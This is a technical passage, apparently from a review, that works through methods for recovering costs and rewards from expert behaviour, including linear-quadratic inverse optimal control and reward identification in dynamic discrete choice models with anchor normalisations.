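With one state variable and one input, the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Suppose the system is $x'=ax+bu$ and we know neither $a$ nor $b$. Somebody has recorded two transitions: from $x=1$ the input $u=1$ led to $x'=2$, and from $x=2$ the input $u=-1$ led to $x'=1$. These inputs came from no particular policy. They give

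$$a+b=2,\qquad 2a-b=1,$$

so $a=b=1$. Demonstrations show separately that the expert applies $u=-0.618x$. If we fix the price of effort at $r=1$, the gain formula $(r+b^2p)K=abp$ and the Riccati equation give

$$p=\frac{K}{b(a-bK)}=\frac{0.618}{0.382}=1.618,\qquad q=p\,(1-a^2+abK)=1.$$

So the expert penalises a unit of deviation as much as a unit of input.

Errors in either the demonstrations or the system data carry over to the inferred $q$. Estimating a gain of 0.628 from the demonstrations would have given $q=1.06$, and estimating $b=1.1$ from the system data would have given $q=1.19$.

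Li and colleagues designed their algorithm for larger systems, where the transitions are noisy, the gain may fit many costs, and the data may arrive one point at a time while the learner is already running.

### Testing a candidate cost

The algorithm assumes the expert's gain $K$ is known exactly. This is reasonable for a linear controller even if noise disturbs the state, because $u=-Kx$ still holds in every state. It would be a poor assumption for an expert whose actions vary in the same state.

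The system data must be persistently exciting. The data in the scalar example meet this condition because the columns $(1,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ are linearly independent. For noisy systems, Li and colleagues also need the inputs to keep varying. They stack overlapping windows of $n+1$ consecutive inputs into a matrix and require its smallest singular value to be at least $\gamma\sqrt{t(n+1)}$ after $t$ steps, where the constant $\gamma$ measures how strongly the inputs excite the system.

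Now take a candidate $Q$, with $R$ fixed as the identity. Consider the total cost of applying some input $u$ in state $x$ and following the expert from then on. This Q-function is quadratic, so we can store it in a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x\\u\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}H\begin{pmatrix}x\\u\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}H_{xx}&H_{ux}^\top\\H_{ux}&H_{uu}\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $Q$ explains the expert's behaviour, $H$ must meet two conditions. The first is consistency over time:

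$$H=\begin{pmatrix}Q&0\\0&I\end{pmatrix}+\Phi^\top H\,\Phi,\qquad \Phi=\begin{pmatrix}A&B\\-KA&-KB\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cost from here equals this step's cost plus the cost from the next state, where the expert chooses the input. The second condition is optimality. The expert's input must minimise the Q-function in every state, which means

$$H_{ux}=H_{uu}K.$$

Li and colleagues prove that a positive semidefinite $Q$ makes $K$ optimal if and only if some positive definite $H$ satisfies both.

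The consistency condition shows why off-policy data are usable. In the scalar example with $q=1$, the diagonal entries of $H$ are 2.618 and the off-diagonal entries are 1.618, so the recorded move $u=1$ from $x=1$ has a Q-value of $2.618+2\times1.618+2.618=8.47$. This matches the cost calculated from the transition, which is $1+1$ for the step plus $1.618\times2^2=6.47$ for following the expert from $x'=2$. The recorded policy's next input doesn't matter, because the calculation uses the expert's input, $-0.618\times2$, instead.

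For a wrong $Q$, we can still solve the consistency condition, but the optimality condition fails. The algorithm measures the failure with the loss

$$f(Q)=\tfrac12\,\lVert H_{ux}-H_{uu}K\rVert^2.$$

In the scalar case, following the expert from $x$ costs $px^2$ with $p=(q+0.382)/0.854$. The residual is $p-0.618(1+p)=0.447(q-1)$, and the loss is simply $f(q)=(q-1)^2/10$.

The loss is a parabola here and convex in general because the consistency condition is linear. $H$ and the residual therefore change linearly with $Q$, which makes the loss a sum of squares of linear expressions. The method needs no inner loop, since the only policy it evaluates is the expert's, which is given.

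### From the gradient to an update

To improve $Q$ we need the gradient of the loss. Changing each entry of $Q$ in turn and solving for $H$ again would work but would be slow. Li and colleagues get the whole gradient from one further linear equation,

$$Z=\Psi+\Phi Z\Phi^\top,$$

where $\Psi$ is a symmetric matrix built from the residual and $K$. The top-left $n\times n$ block of $Z$ is the gradient. Both this equation and the consistency condition are Lyapunov equations, a standard type that software solves quickly. For the scalar candidate $q=2$, the residual is 0.447 and the second equation gives a gradient of 0.2, which agrees with the derivative $(q-1)/5$.

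Plain gradient descent could produce a $Q$ that rewards some deviations. An interior-point method prevents this by adding a barrier and minimising

$$f(Q)-\mu\log\det Q.$$

The barrier grows without limit as $Q$ approaches the edge of the positive definite matrices. As the algorithm reduces $\mu$ from a large value towards zero, the minimiser moves along a curve called the central path. In the scalar case the minimiser solves $q(q-1)/5=\mu$, which gives $q=2$ for $\mu=0.4$, 1.62 for $\mu=0.2$ and 1.05 for $\mu=0.01$. The algorithm approximates these points by taking one Newton-type step towards each. A step from $q=2$ with $\mu=0.2$ lands at 1.67, close to the exact value of 1.62.

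The online version does the following each time a new state and input arrive:

1. It updates two averages of products of the recorded states and inputs. Their size doesn't depend on the length of the record, so the old data can be thrown away.
2. It solves the two Lyapunov equations for the current $Q$ with the new averages.
3. It lowers $\mu$ to $\mu_0/k$, where $k$ counts the updates so far.
4. It solves a linear system for the step and changes $Q$ once.

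One step per data point can be enough because the estimate of $\Phi$ is an average over the observations. After $t$ observations, a new one changes this estimate by at most a constant divided by $t$, so the previous $Q$ is still close to the central path of the new problem.

### What the convergence theorem covers

The theorem bounds the duality gap, which here is the inner product of $Q$ with the gradient of the loss. In the scalar case it is $q(q-1)/5$. A gap of zero means $Q$ minimises the current loss. Li and colleagues show that after $k$ updates the gap is at most $9/(8k)$ times its initial value, so 113 updates are enough to reduce it at least a hundredfold.

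This requires a high enough signal-to-noise ratio $\gamma/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the largest disturbance that can hit the state in one step. If the noise is too strong, the estimated system may be unstable under the expert's gain, and the consistency condition then no longer describes a finite cost. The threshold depends on the true system's stability under the expert's gain, the size of that gain, and how easily the inputs can steer the state. A learner without a model doesn't know these properties but can bound them from the initial data, although this requires an even higher ratio.

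One of the theorem's stated conditions cannot hold. The schedule $\mu_0/k$ halves $\mu$ between the first and second updates, so the theorem requires that the iteration stay near the central path when $\mu$ is halved. But by its formula for the fastest safe decrease, $\mu$ must keep at least 67 per cent of its value with one state variable and 72 per cent with two. Reducing $\mu$ more slowly at the start should repair the proof without changing the $1/k$ rate, since later steps in the schedule reduce $\mu$ by much smaller proportions.

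More importantly, the gap is measured in the loss computed from the estimated dynamics. The paper's bound on the error in those dynamics is proportional to $\kappa/\gamma$ and does not shrink with more data. So the theorem doesn't prove that $Q$ approaches a cost that would produce the expert's gain in the real system. The error bound is probably pessimistic, because the noise is independent with mean zero and averaging normally reduces such errors.

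### What did the experiments measure?

Li and colleagues' first experiment used a randomly generated system with two state variables and one input. Starting from 20 initial observations, the duality gap fell smoothly towards zero over 100 updates. They then ran 300 updates, computed the loss with the true $A$ and $B$, and compared it with the loss of a method that had the true matrices and no noise. The difference shrank as the updates went on.

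The loss compares policies. It tells us whether the recovered cost would make the expert's gain optimal, and the paper gives the expert's true $Q$ but never the recovered one. As with the cart, $Q$ has three unknown entries and $K$ only two numbers, and the published matrices let us work out how much freedom that leaves. The true cost is

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.503&-0.205\\-0.205&0.338\end{pmatrix},$$

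and the construction from the previous section gives a whole line of other positive semidefinite matrices with the same optimal gain. Along it the off-diagonal entry runs from −0.39 to 0.49, and the top-left entry from 0.44 to 0.72. We can't even tell from the gain whether deviations of the same sign in both variables make each other worse or partly offset each other.

The barrier decides which of these costs comes out. As $\mu$ goes to zero, the central path ends at the solution with the largest determinant. With exact dynamics, that is

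$$\begin{pmatrix}0.584&0.051\\0.051&0.337\end{pmatrix},$$

whose off-diagonal entry has the wrong sign. An algorithm that followed the path perfectly would therefore return this matrix, whichever cost on the line the expert actually had.

The second experiment simulated a drone that follows waypoints while keeping away from people. Its cost has a term for effort, a term for distance from the waypoint, and a penalty that decays exponentially with distance from each person. Li and colleagues fixed the weight on effort and made the other weights sum to one. That left two unknowns, the trade-off between the waypoints and the people and the rate at which the penalty decays. The loss fell, and a path computed from the recovered weights closely followed the demonstrated path. Li and colleagues again don't compare the recovered weights with the true ones. They could well be close, because a whole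 path gives many equations for two unknowns, but a path that stays far from everyone would barely constrain the decay rate.

### Is this really model-free?

The online algorithm never prints out $A$ and $B$, but it uses them at every step. Its estimate of $\Phi$ is

$$\hat\Phi_t=\begin{pmatrix}I\\-K\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\hat A_t&\hat B_t\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\hat A_t$ and $\hat B_t$ are the ordinary least-squares estimates from the data so far. The averages in step 1 are just what one needs to update those estimates recursively. The method is model-free in the sense that it starts without a model.

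Control engineers distinguish between indirect methods, which first identify the system and then solve the inverse problem as if the estimate were exact, and direct methods, which go from data to cost in one procedure. Li and colleagues call their method direct but say it essentially converges to the indirect method's solution. The two differ in the computation each new observation requires. An indirect method solves a complete inverse problem again, while theirs takes a single step. Both extract the same information from the same data, and both would go wrong in the same way if the real system were nonlinear or had an unrecorded state variable.

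### Other methods and their data

Several other groups have tried to avoid an explicit model. *Inverse reinforcement learning by expert imitation for the stochastic linear-quadratic optimal control* (Sun and Jia, 2024) uses inverse policy iteration. Du and colleagues extend this method to systems with random jumps and add a version of inverse Q-learning, which Xue and colleagues had developed for discrete-time systems. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (Nguyen and Dao, 2026) replaces the iterations with one convex program. *Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems* (Jabbari Asl and Uchibe, 2025) does not assume linear dynamics.

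| Method | Data | Assumed known | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Expert's gain; any persistently exciting system data | $R$ | Duality gap falls as $1/k$ if noise is weak relative to excitation |
| Sun and Jia, inverse policy iteration | Expert's states and inputs; one learner run with added noise | A value for $R$; a stabilising gain for the run | Converges to an equivalent cost from a small enough start; every intermediate gain is stabilising |
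| Du and colleagues, inverse policy iteration | One learner run with added noise | Expert's gain; a value for $R$; a stabilising gain for the run | As for Sun and Jia |
| Du and colleagues, inverse Q-learning | Expert's trajectories, with noise added to the expert's inputs | Expert's gain; a value for $R$ | As for Sun and Jia |
| Nguyen and Dao, convex program | Expert's states and inputs; exciting learner data | A value for $R$ | Exact reformulation of the model-based problem if data are free of noise |
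| Jabbari Asl and Uchibe | Expert and learner trajectories | Basis functions for the input dynamics, cost and value function | May stop at a local minimum |

In this table, the learner is a second system with the same dynamics as the expert's, on which the researcher can run experiments. A stabilising gain is one that brings the state back to zero. Finding one without a model can itself be a problem, which Li's method avoids by using any available exciting data.

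### Inverse policy iteration

This method begins with a cost that is too small and raises it until the expert's gain becomes optimal. Each round has three steps. The first evaluates the expert's gain under the current $Q$, as in the consistency condition above. The second finds the gain $K'$ that minimises the resulting Q-function. If the current $Q$ were right, $K'$ would equal $K$. The third adds a correction to the cost:

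$$Q_{\text{new}}=Q+(K-K')^\top H_{uu}(K-K').$$

This is the amount that makes $K'$ exactly optimal for the new cost, and the correction vanishes only when $K'=K$.

We can try the discrete-time version on the scalar example, where the answer is $q=1$. If we start from $q=0.2$, the first round gives $K'=0.405$ and raises $q$ to 0.276, and the second raises it to 0.335. Progress then slows because the correction depends on the square of the gain error, and reaching 0.9 takes about 100 rounds. If we start from $q=2$, the estimate moves away from the answer because the correction can never be negative. The first round raises $q$ to 2.05, and later rounds raise it further.

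That is why the convergence theorems of Sun and Jia, and of Du and colleagues, require a starting cost below some cost that explains the expert. Nobody knows that cost in advance, so in practice one starts with a very small cost. Sun and Jia used 0.2 on the diagonal and Du and colleagues used 0.01. Li's algorithm instead starts where the gradient is positive definite, which the learner can check from data. In the scalar case, this means starting above the answer.

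The claim to avoid system identification is more substantial in these two papers, which study continuous-time systems where the state and input affect the size of the random disturbances as well as the average motion. A least-squares estimate of $A$ and $B$ would not capture how this extra noise adds to the quadratic cost. The algorithms instead use the learner's run to solve directly for $P$ and the matrix combinations that appear in the gain formula. With two state variables and one input, each round has six unknowns. Every round can use the same recorded run because the equations correct for the difference between the recorded input and the one the expert would have applied.

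These equations hold for expected values, which the proofs treat as known exactly. A finite record of a noisy system gives only estimates of those values.

In the example of Sun and Jia, the expert's cost was $\text{diag}(5,5)$ and the learner used the correct $R=1$. The recovered cost was

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.20&2.31\\2.31&5.16\end{pmatrix},$$

and its gain agreed with the expert's to within about 0.01. A unit deviation in the direction $(0.91,-0.42)$ costs 5 under the expert's weights but only 0.14 under the recovered ones.

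Du and colleagues ran both of their algorithms on one expert, whose cost was $\text{diag}(1,3)$ with $R=5$. The recovered costs were

$$\begin{pmatrix}5.98&-0.53\\-0.53&0.07\end{pmatrix}\ \text{(inverse Q-learning)},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}4.38&-1.06\\-1.06&0.44\end{pmatrix}\ \text{(inverse policy iteration)}.$$

The reported gains were within 0.016 of the expert's. The expert penalises the second variable three times as heavily as the first, but the recovered costs penalise the first more heavily, by a factor of about 90 in one case and 10 in the other. Both papers aim only for an equivalent cost, so these runs succeeded by that standard, but the recovered costs would be a bad guide to what the expert cares about.

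### Inverse Q-learning and the expert's noise

Inverse Q-learning follows the same three steps but estimates the whole Q-function matrix from the expert's trajectories. Undisturbed demonstrations can't determine this matrix because they are never persistently exciting, so Du and colleagues add a probing signal to the expert's input. They call the algorithm off-policy because the data don't come from the gains it computes. But collecting the data still requires disturbing the expert at work, which for the intensive care doctors would mean randomly altering their doses.

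The implementation also departs from the proof. The derivation of the equation for the matrix assumes that the expert's input is exactly its linear policy, but the implementation puts the disturbed inputs into that equation without correcting for the disturbance. In the reported example, the entry of the matrix for the input should be about 5.02 for the expert's own cost ($R$ plus a small term due to noise), but the learned entry is 56.8. Although the final gain is nearly right because it depends only on ratios of entries, the matrix can't be the Q-function that the theory describes. Their inverse policy iteration doesn't have this problem because its equations include the correction.

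### One convex program

Nguyen and Dao start from the fact that, for any matrix $P$, $x'^\top Px'$ is a quadratic function of the previous state and input. Its coefficients are the entries of a matrix $M$ with blocks $A^\top PA$, $A^\top PB$ and $B^\top PB$, and the dynamics enter the Riccati equation and the gain formula only through these blocks. Each recorded transition gives one linear equation between $P$ and $M$ that doesn't involve $A$ or $B$ explicitly. Nguyen and Dao then choose the $P$ and $M$ that make the expert's gain as nearly optimal as possible, subject to a matrix inequality that keeps the implied $Q$ positive semidefinite. They solve this problem once with a standard solver, which needs neither an initial guess of the cost function nor a stabilising gain.

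In the scalar example we need a third transition for this, say from $x=1$ with $u=0$ to $x'=1$. The three equations are

$$4p=m_{xx}+2m_{xu}+m_{uu},\qquad p=4m_{xx}-4m_{xu}+m_{uu},\qquad p=m_{xx},$$

and they give $m_{xx}=m_{xu}=m_{uu}=p$, as they should for $a=b=1$. Two transitions were enough to find $a$ and $b$. The extra one is the price of treating $a^2p$, $abp$ and $b^2p$ as three separate unknowns although only two numbers lie behind them. With $n$ states and $m$ inputs, the count is $(n+m)(n+m+1)/2$ transitions instead of $n+m$, so ten instead of four for the paper's power-system example.

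The proof that the program is exact assumes noiseless data. With many noisy transitions, usually no positive definite $P$ satisfies all the equations, and one would have to relax them. A least-squares estimate of the dynamics can use the same noisy data without this difficulty.

On the power system, which has three state variables and one input, Nguyen and Dao report a gain error of $10^{-6}$ when they supply the exact expert gain. Their run of Xue and colleagues' inverse Q-learning had an error of 0.74. When they supplied a gain that was off by 0.5, they reported an error of only $1.7\times10^{-5}$ for their program. It is hard to see how this could be the distance to the expert's true gain, because the program's only information about the expert is the supplied estimate, and the learner's data can't correct it. The figure would make sense as the distance to the estimate, in which case it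 shows that the solver works but not that it is robust to a wrong gain.

The paper also considers a learner whose dynamics differ from the expert's in ways that its own inputs could cancel. The learner can then reproduce the expert's motion, but the gain this requires may not be optimal for any ordinary quadratic cost. Nguyen and Dao add a cost term that multiplies state by input, which makes every stabilising gain optimal for some cost. In a simulated example, the new controller reproduced the expert's motion almost exactly.

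This flexibility makes the cost less informative. Once the cross term is available, we can write down

$$\text{cost}=(u+Kx)^\top R\,(u+Kx),$$

which charges the agent only for departing from its own policy. Any gain $K$ is optimal for it. It is the quadratic counterpart of the reward that pays 1 for whatever the expert does, and a cost family that includes it can't be refuted by any stable linear behaviour.

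### Nonlinear costs and nonlinear dynamics

For the drone, Li and colleagues kept the dynamics linear and let the cost be nonlinear. They assumed that the expert plans with differential dynamic programming, which repeatedly approximates the cost by a quadratic function around a trial path and improves the path. At the expert's final path, no small change of input can lower the total cost, so the derivative of the Q-function with respect to the input should be zero at every step. The learner computes these derivatives for candidate weights, working backwards from the end of the path, and uses the sum of their squares as its loss. A second backward recursion gives the gradient, so again the learner does not have to solve the planning problem for each candidate. However, the loss may not be convex, and Li and colleagues do not prove convergence for this case.

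Jabbari Asl and Uchibe allow nonlinear dynamics of the form

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u,$$

where the effect of the input may depend on the state but must be proportional to $u$. The cost is a function of the state plus $u^\top Ru$. The learner has to know in advance a set of basis functions from which it can build $g$, the state cost and the value function, and the derivation neglects any error in these representations.

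Their algorithm first adjusts $R$ and the value function until the inputs they imply match the expert's inputs at the states the expert visited. It then finds the state cost from the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time version of the recursion for the value function. It solves a forward control problem only once, at the start, and never applies its intermediate policies to the real system.

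If $g$ is known, expert data alone are enough. The equation contains the state's velocity, which we can observe along the expert's path, so we don't need to know $f$. Similarly, in the scalar example, we can learn from demonstrations that $K=0.618$ and that the state shrinks to $a-bK=0.382$ of its value at each step. If we also know that $b=1$, we can deduce that $a=1$ without any system data.

Estimating $R$ matters when there are several inputs. The linear methods above fix $R$, which is harmless with a single input because it only sets the scale of the cost. With two inputs, $R$ also sets their relative weights, and a wrong choice may leave no solution. Take two state variables and $B=I$. The gain formula then becomes $RK=P(A-K)$, so the observed dynamics and gain determine the product $R^{-1}P$. If the expert has $R=\text{diag}(1,4)$ and a $P$ with nonzero off-diagonal entries, this product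 isn't symmetric. A learner that assumes $R=I$ would need a $P$ equal to this product, but $P$ must be symmetric, so none exists. The convergence theorems for inverse policy iteration don't apply here, since they assume that an equivalent cost exists for the chosen $R$.

Estimating $R$ makes the problem nonconvex, because the implied input depends on the inverse of $R$ multiplied by the value function. The search can therefore stop at a local minimum, and even a good match may imply a state cost that is negative somewhere. In either case, Jabbari Asl and Uchibe restart the algorithm from a new initial cost.

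## How can a reward be computed from logged choices alone?

When the expert chooses among a few distinct actions, the analyst can compute the reward from a log of states, actions and next states, but must assume one number per state. Econometricians worked out this calculation for models like Rust's, and it also applies in machine learning because both fields use the same model.

### Why taste shocks and an entropy bonus give the same choices

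In the econometric version, the agent's payoff from action $a$ is $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon_a$. The private shocks $\varepsilon_a$ are independent across actions and time steps, and each has a Gumbel distribution,

$$\Pr(\varepsilon_a\le x)=\exp\big(-e^{-(x+c)}\big),$$

where $c\approx0.577$ makes the mean zero. To find the distribution of the best payoff, we multiply the probabilities that each payoff stays below $x$:

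$$\prod_a\exp\big(-e^{-(x+c)}e^{Q(s,a)}\big)=\exp\Big(-e^{-(x+c)}\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big).$$

The highest payoff has the same distribution shifted by $\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$, so this shift is the average payoff of an agent who always picks the best option. Whatever the highest payoff is, the probability that it came from action $a$ is proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$, which is the soft-optimal formula.

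In the machine learning version, the agent picks probabilities $q_a$ to maximise $\sum_a q_aQ(s,a)-\sum_a q_a\log q_a$, where the second term, including its minus sign, is the entropy bonus. Setting the derivative to zero under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one gives $q_a\propto\exp Q(s,a)$. Substituting this back gives a maximum of $\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$ again. Since the two versions have the same policy and state value, they also have the same recursion for $Q$.

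The shocks help explain the agreement. An agent takes an unattractive action only when that action's shock is large, and Kang derives that the average shock of an action, given that the agent chose it, is $-\log\pi(a|s)$. Averaged over the agent's choices, this is exactly the entropy. For example, with Q-values of 2 and 1, the agent takes the better action 73 per cent of the time, with an average shock of 0.31, and the other action 27 per cent of the time, with an average shock of 1.31. The overall average is 0.58, which equals the entropy of these choice probabilities.

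*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two literatures together on this basis. The equivalence requires the shocks to be independent over time. If a mechanic told Zurcher that an engine was failing, that private information would affect his choices for months, and the formula would no longer describe them.

### Three steps from frequencies to rewards

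Suppose we know the reward of the anchor action, $a_0$, in every state. The calculation then has three steps.

1. The ratio of two choice probabilities gives a difference in Q-values: $Q(s,a)-Q(s,a_0)=\log\pi(a|s)-\log\pi(a_0|s)$.
2. The soft-optimal formula also gives $Q(s,a_0)=V(s)+\log\pi(a_0|s)$. Combining this with the definition of $Q(s,a_0)$ gives an equation in which only the value function is unknown:
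$$V(s)=r(s,a_0)-\log\pi(a_0|s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\,|\,s,a_0].$$
3. Once we have $V$, every other reward follows from $r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')|s,a]$.

The equation in step 2 is linear, and it has a unique solution because $\gamma<1$. It has the same form as the ordinary value-function equation for a policy that always takes the anchor action. Kang credits step 1 to Hotz and Miller (1993).

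In a small version of the bus problem, an engine is either fresh or worn, and each month the manager keeps or replaces it. A fresh engine that he keeps has an even chance of being worn next month, a worn one that he keeps stays worn, and replacing either one gives a fresh engine next month. The discount factor is 0.9. In the log, he replaces 10 per cent of fresh engines and 50 per cent of worn ones. We take "replace" as the anchor and assume it costs 4 in either condition.

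Replacing leads to a fresh engine, so step 2 for a fresh engine is $V(F)=-4+2.30+0.9\,V(F)$, which gives $V(F)=-16.97$. For a worn engine, $V(W)=-4+0.69+0.9\,V(F)=-18.58$. Step 3 then gives

$$r(F,\text{keep})=-0.11-16.97+0.9\times17.78=-1.08,$$
$$r(W,\text{keep})=-0.69-18.58+0.9\times18.58=-2.55.$$

So a fresh engine costs 1.08 a month to run and a worn one 2.55. These figures, like the 4, are in units of the shocks' scale. That scale can't be inferred from the choices, so knowing a price in dollars is not enough to determine the 4.

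We also assumed the discount factor. If we had instead assumed that the manager ignores the future, the same log and anchor would have given running costs of 1.80 and 4.00, which fit the log just as perfectly. Choice frequencies alone can't identify the discount factor, but *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) shows that restrictions on the shape of the payoffs can.

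### What the anchor decides

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026) point out in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* that the policy is the same whichever action we choose as the anchor and whatever reward we give it. The anchor and its reward determine which of the equivalent rewards we recover, so no amount of choice data can show that we recovered the wrong one.

An error that is the same in every state doesn't change any decisions. If replacement really costs 5, all four reward values fall by 1. But suppose that replacing a worn engine costs 6, perhaps because a fresh one has resale value. The table compares this case with two reward functions that don't rely on an anchor, one whose rewards sum to zero in each state and one that is the logarithm of the policy. All four reward functions in the table reproduce the log exactly. The last column gives the predicted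 replacement rates if the buses move to longer routes, so that a fresh engine is always worn after a month.

| Assumption | Keep fresh | Keep worn | Replace fresh | Replace worn | Replacements on longer routes (fresh, worn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement costs 4 | −1.08 | −2.55 | −4 | −4 | 13%, 39% |
| Replacement costs 4 or 6 | −0.18 | −2.75 | −4 | −6 | 17%, 26% |
| Rewards sum to zero | 1.25 | 0.30 | −1.25 | −0.30 | 11%, 46% |
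| Reward is log-policy | −0.11 | −0.69 | −2.30 | −0.69 | 10%, 50% |

The forecasts for worn engines range from 26 to 50 per cent. The log-policy describes an agent that ignores the future, so it predicts no response to this or any other change in how engines wear.

If the routes stay the same and the cost of replacement rises by 1 in both conditions, every row predicts the same new rates, 4.6 per cent for fresh engines and 34 per cent for worn ones. This is because the four rewards differ only by potential shaping, and making the same change to each preserves that difference. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, develop a general framework for determining which predictions are identified even when the reward is not. Rust's question about engine prices has an identified answer, provided we know how many units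 of reward a dollar is worth.

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove a related result. As long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, the log-policy correctly gives the difference in value between any two policies. It also correctly predicts what the agent would do if some actions were no longer available. Someone with only these questions doesn't need an anchor.

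Even a simple price change is harder to analyse when several agents respond to each other. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a change in one firm's payoffs alters its behaviour and therefore its rivals' environment, so the prediction again depends on the normalisation.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which choice patterns the model can represent. That is true of the environment in the log. On the longer routes, though, the assumption that replacement costs the same at any mileage is a factual claim about engines, and the forecast is wrong if that cost varies with mileage. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) makes the general point that no data can determine a prediction that differs between equivalent models, and recommends reporting which predictions depend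 on the normalisation.

Rust's model had the same feature. He estimated the replacement cost instead of taking it as given, but he assumed it was constant across mileages, and this assumption selects the reward.

We can also report a range. If we know that replacing a fresh engine costs 4, but only that replacing a worn one costs between 4 and 6, the forecast for worn engines on the longer routes is 26 to 39 per cent. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues recommend this in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* because only a narrow set of predictions has a single answer.

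### Other normalisations

An anchor is a special case of a broader condition, which fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy $\mu$:

$$\sum_a\mu(a|s)\,r(s,a)=g(s).$$

If $\mu$ always takes one action in each state, this is an anchor, and the action may differ between states. In intensive care, it could be the standard treatment for that patient. If $\mu$ is uniform and $g=0$, the rewards in each state sum to zero. In the table, this seemingly neutral choice makes replacing a fresh engine four times as costly as replacing a worn one, which is implausible. We can also determine $g$ by fixing the long-run value of the reference policy, for example from records of how patients fare under standard care.

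The most interesting choice is to let $\mu$ be the expert's own policy, because other data can then supply $g$. Suppose the company's accounts gave the average monthly cost of a bus by engine condition, but not which engines the company replaced. The first row of the table implies averages of 1.37 for fresh engines and 3.28 for worn ones, while the second implies 0.56 and 4.38. We could therefore use the accounts to distinguish the two rows, provided the accounts recorded everything the manager cared about. But Rust's manager also cared about passengers' goodwill, which isn't in the accounts.

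### Classification followed by regressions

With two engine conditions we can count frequencies and solve the equations by hand. With continuous states we have to estimate functions instead, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does this with standard tools. The method, GenPQR, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state. Its log-probabilities are the estimate $\hat u(s,a)$ of $\log\pi(a|s)$.
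2. Start with $\hat Q=0$. For every transition in the log, compute the target
$$y=\hat u(s,a)-g(s)+\gamma\sum_{a'}\mu(a'|s')\,\hat Q(s',a'),$$
fit a new $\hat Q$ by regressing $y$ on $(s,a)$, and repeat.
3. Return $\hat r(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\sum_b\mu(b|s)\hat Q(s,b)+g(s)$.

The regressions perform off-policy evaluation, since they compute the Q-function of the reference policy, with $\hat u-g$ as its reward, from data that the expert's policy produced. In the bus example with "replace" as the anchor, they converge to 19.90 for keeping a fresh engine and 16.97 for replacing it, and step 3 gives $19.90-16.97-4=-1.08$ as before. The method never estimates the transition probabilities, because a regression on $(s,a)$ averages over the next states.

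But repeated regressions don't always converge. Kang gives an example with two states, where the first always leads to the second and the second always leads to itself. All rewards are zero and the discount factor is 0.99. The fitted value is $\theta$ in the first state and $2\theta$ in the second, so $\theta=0$ is exactly right. But if 99 per cent of the data come from the first state, each regression multiplies $\theta$ by about 1.94, and any initial error grows without limit. GenPQR's error bound excludes such cases by assuming that the data cover the states the reference policy would visit and that the regression can nearly represent each new target.

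The experiments compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, a neural-network method that Geng and colleagues published in 2020. DeepPQR also uses an anchor, but it fits its central regression only to the transitions in which the expert took the anchor action. The test environment, adapted from the DeepPQR paper, has five-dimensional continuous states, five actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an anchor whose true reward is zero. Both methods received the same estimated policy, and each result is an average over 100 runs.

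With 200 short trajectories and a rare anchor, the log contained only 311 anchor transitions. The mean squared error of the reward was 2.60 for DeepPQR and 0.91 for GenPQR, and the correlations with the true reward were 0.46 and 0.66. With 2,500 trajectories and 6,280 anchor transitions, the errors were 0.70 and 0.60, and both correlations were 0.73. When the number of actions rose from five to 40 with the same amount of data, anchor transitions fell from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. GenPQR's advantage therefore comes mainly from using the rest of the log when anchor transitions are scarce.

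The choice of classifier and regression method mattered as much. On 1,000 trajectories, GenPQR had an error of 0.37 with an ordinary classifier and 0.63 with a policy from an adversarial method. Replacing the neural network in the regressions with boosted decision trees raised the error to 1.07, above DeepPQR's 0.79.

A further experiment used 20 actions and added a second dataset that recorded states and outcomes but not actions, like the company accounts above. With 100 extra trajectories, the error was 0.45, no better than the anchor's 0.44, but with 5,000 it fell to 0.21, compared with 2.25 for DeepPQR.

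In all of these tests, the simulated agent's reward satisfied the assumed normalisation. The tests therefore measure how well the methods estimate the normalised reward, but can't show what happens when the normalisation is wrong. The gain from the second dataset also requires the average recorded outcome to equal the agent's reward. In a hospital, that would mean assuming that the doctors were maximising the recorded outcome, which is much of what we wanted to find out.

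### The double-sampling bias

Kang and colleagues avoid the repeated regressions by fitting the Q-function directly, with a single objective. For a candidate $Q$, let $V_Q(s)=\log\sum_b\exp Q(s,b)$ and let $\pi_Q$ be its soft-optimal policy. They minimise the average over the log of

$$-\log\pi_Q(a|s)+\mathbf 1\{a=a_0\}\Big(r(s,a_0)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_Q(s')|s,a_0]-Q(s,a_0)\Big)^2.$$

The log-probability fits the differences between Q-values in each state. The squared term, which applies only when the expert took the anchor action, fits the level of the Q-values. The expression in the large brackets is the Bellman error, the amount by which $Q$ violates the Bellman recursion. The objective contains no unknown reward, so fitting it doesn't require an inner loop that solves a control problem for each guess at the reward.

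The difficulty is the expectation over next states. A log of continuous states normally contains only one next state for each state and action. The obvious substitute is the temporal-difference error, which uses that one observation:

$$\delta=r(s,a)+\gamma V_Q(s')-Q(s,a).$$

Its mean over next states is the Bellman error. But the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, and the only random part of $\delta$ is $\gamma V_Q(s')$. Therefore

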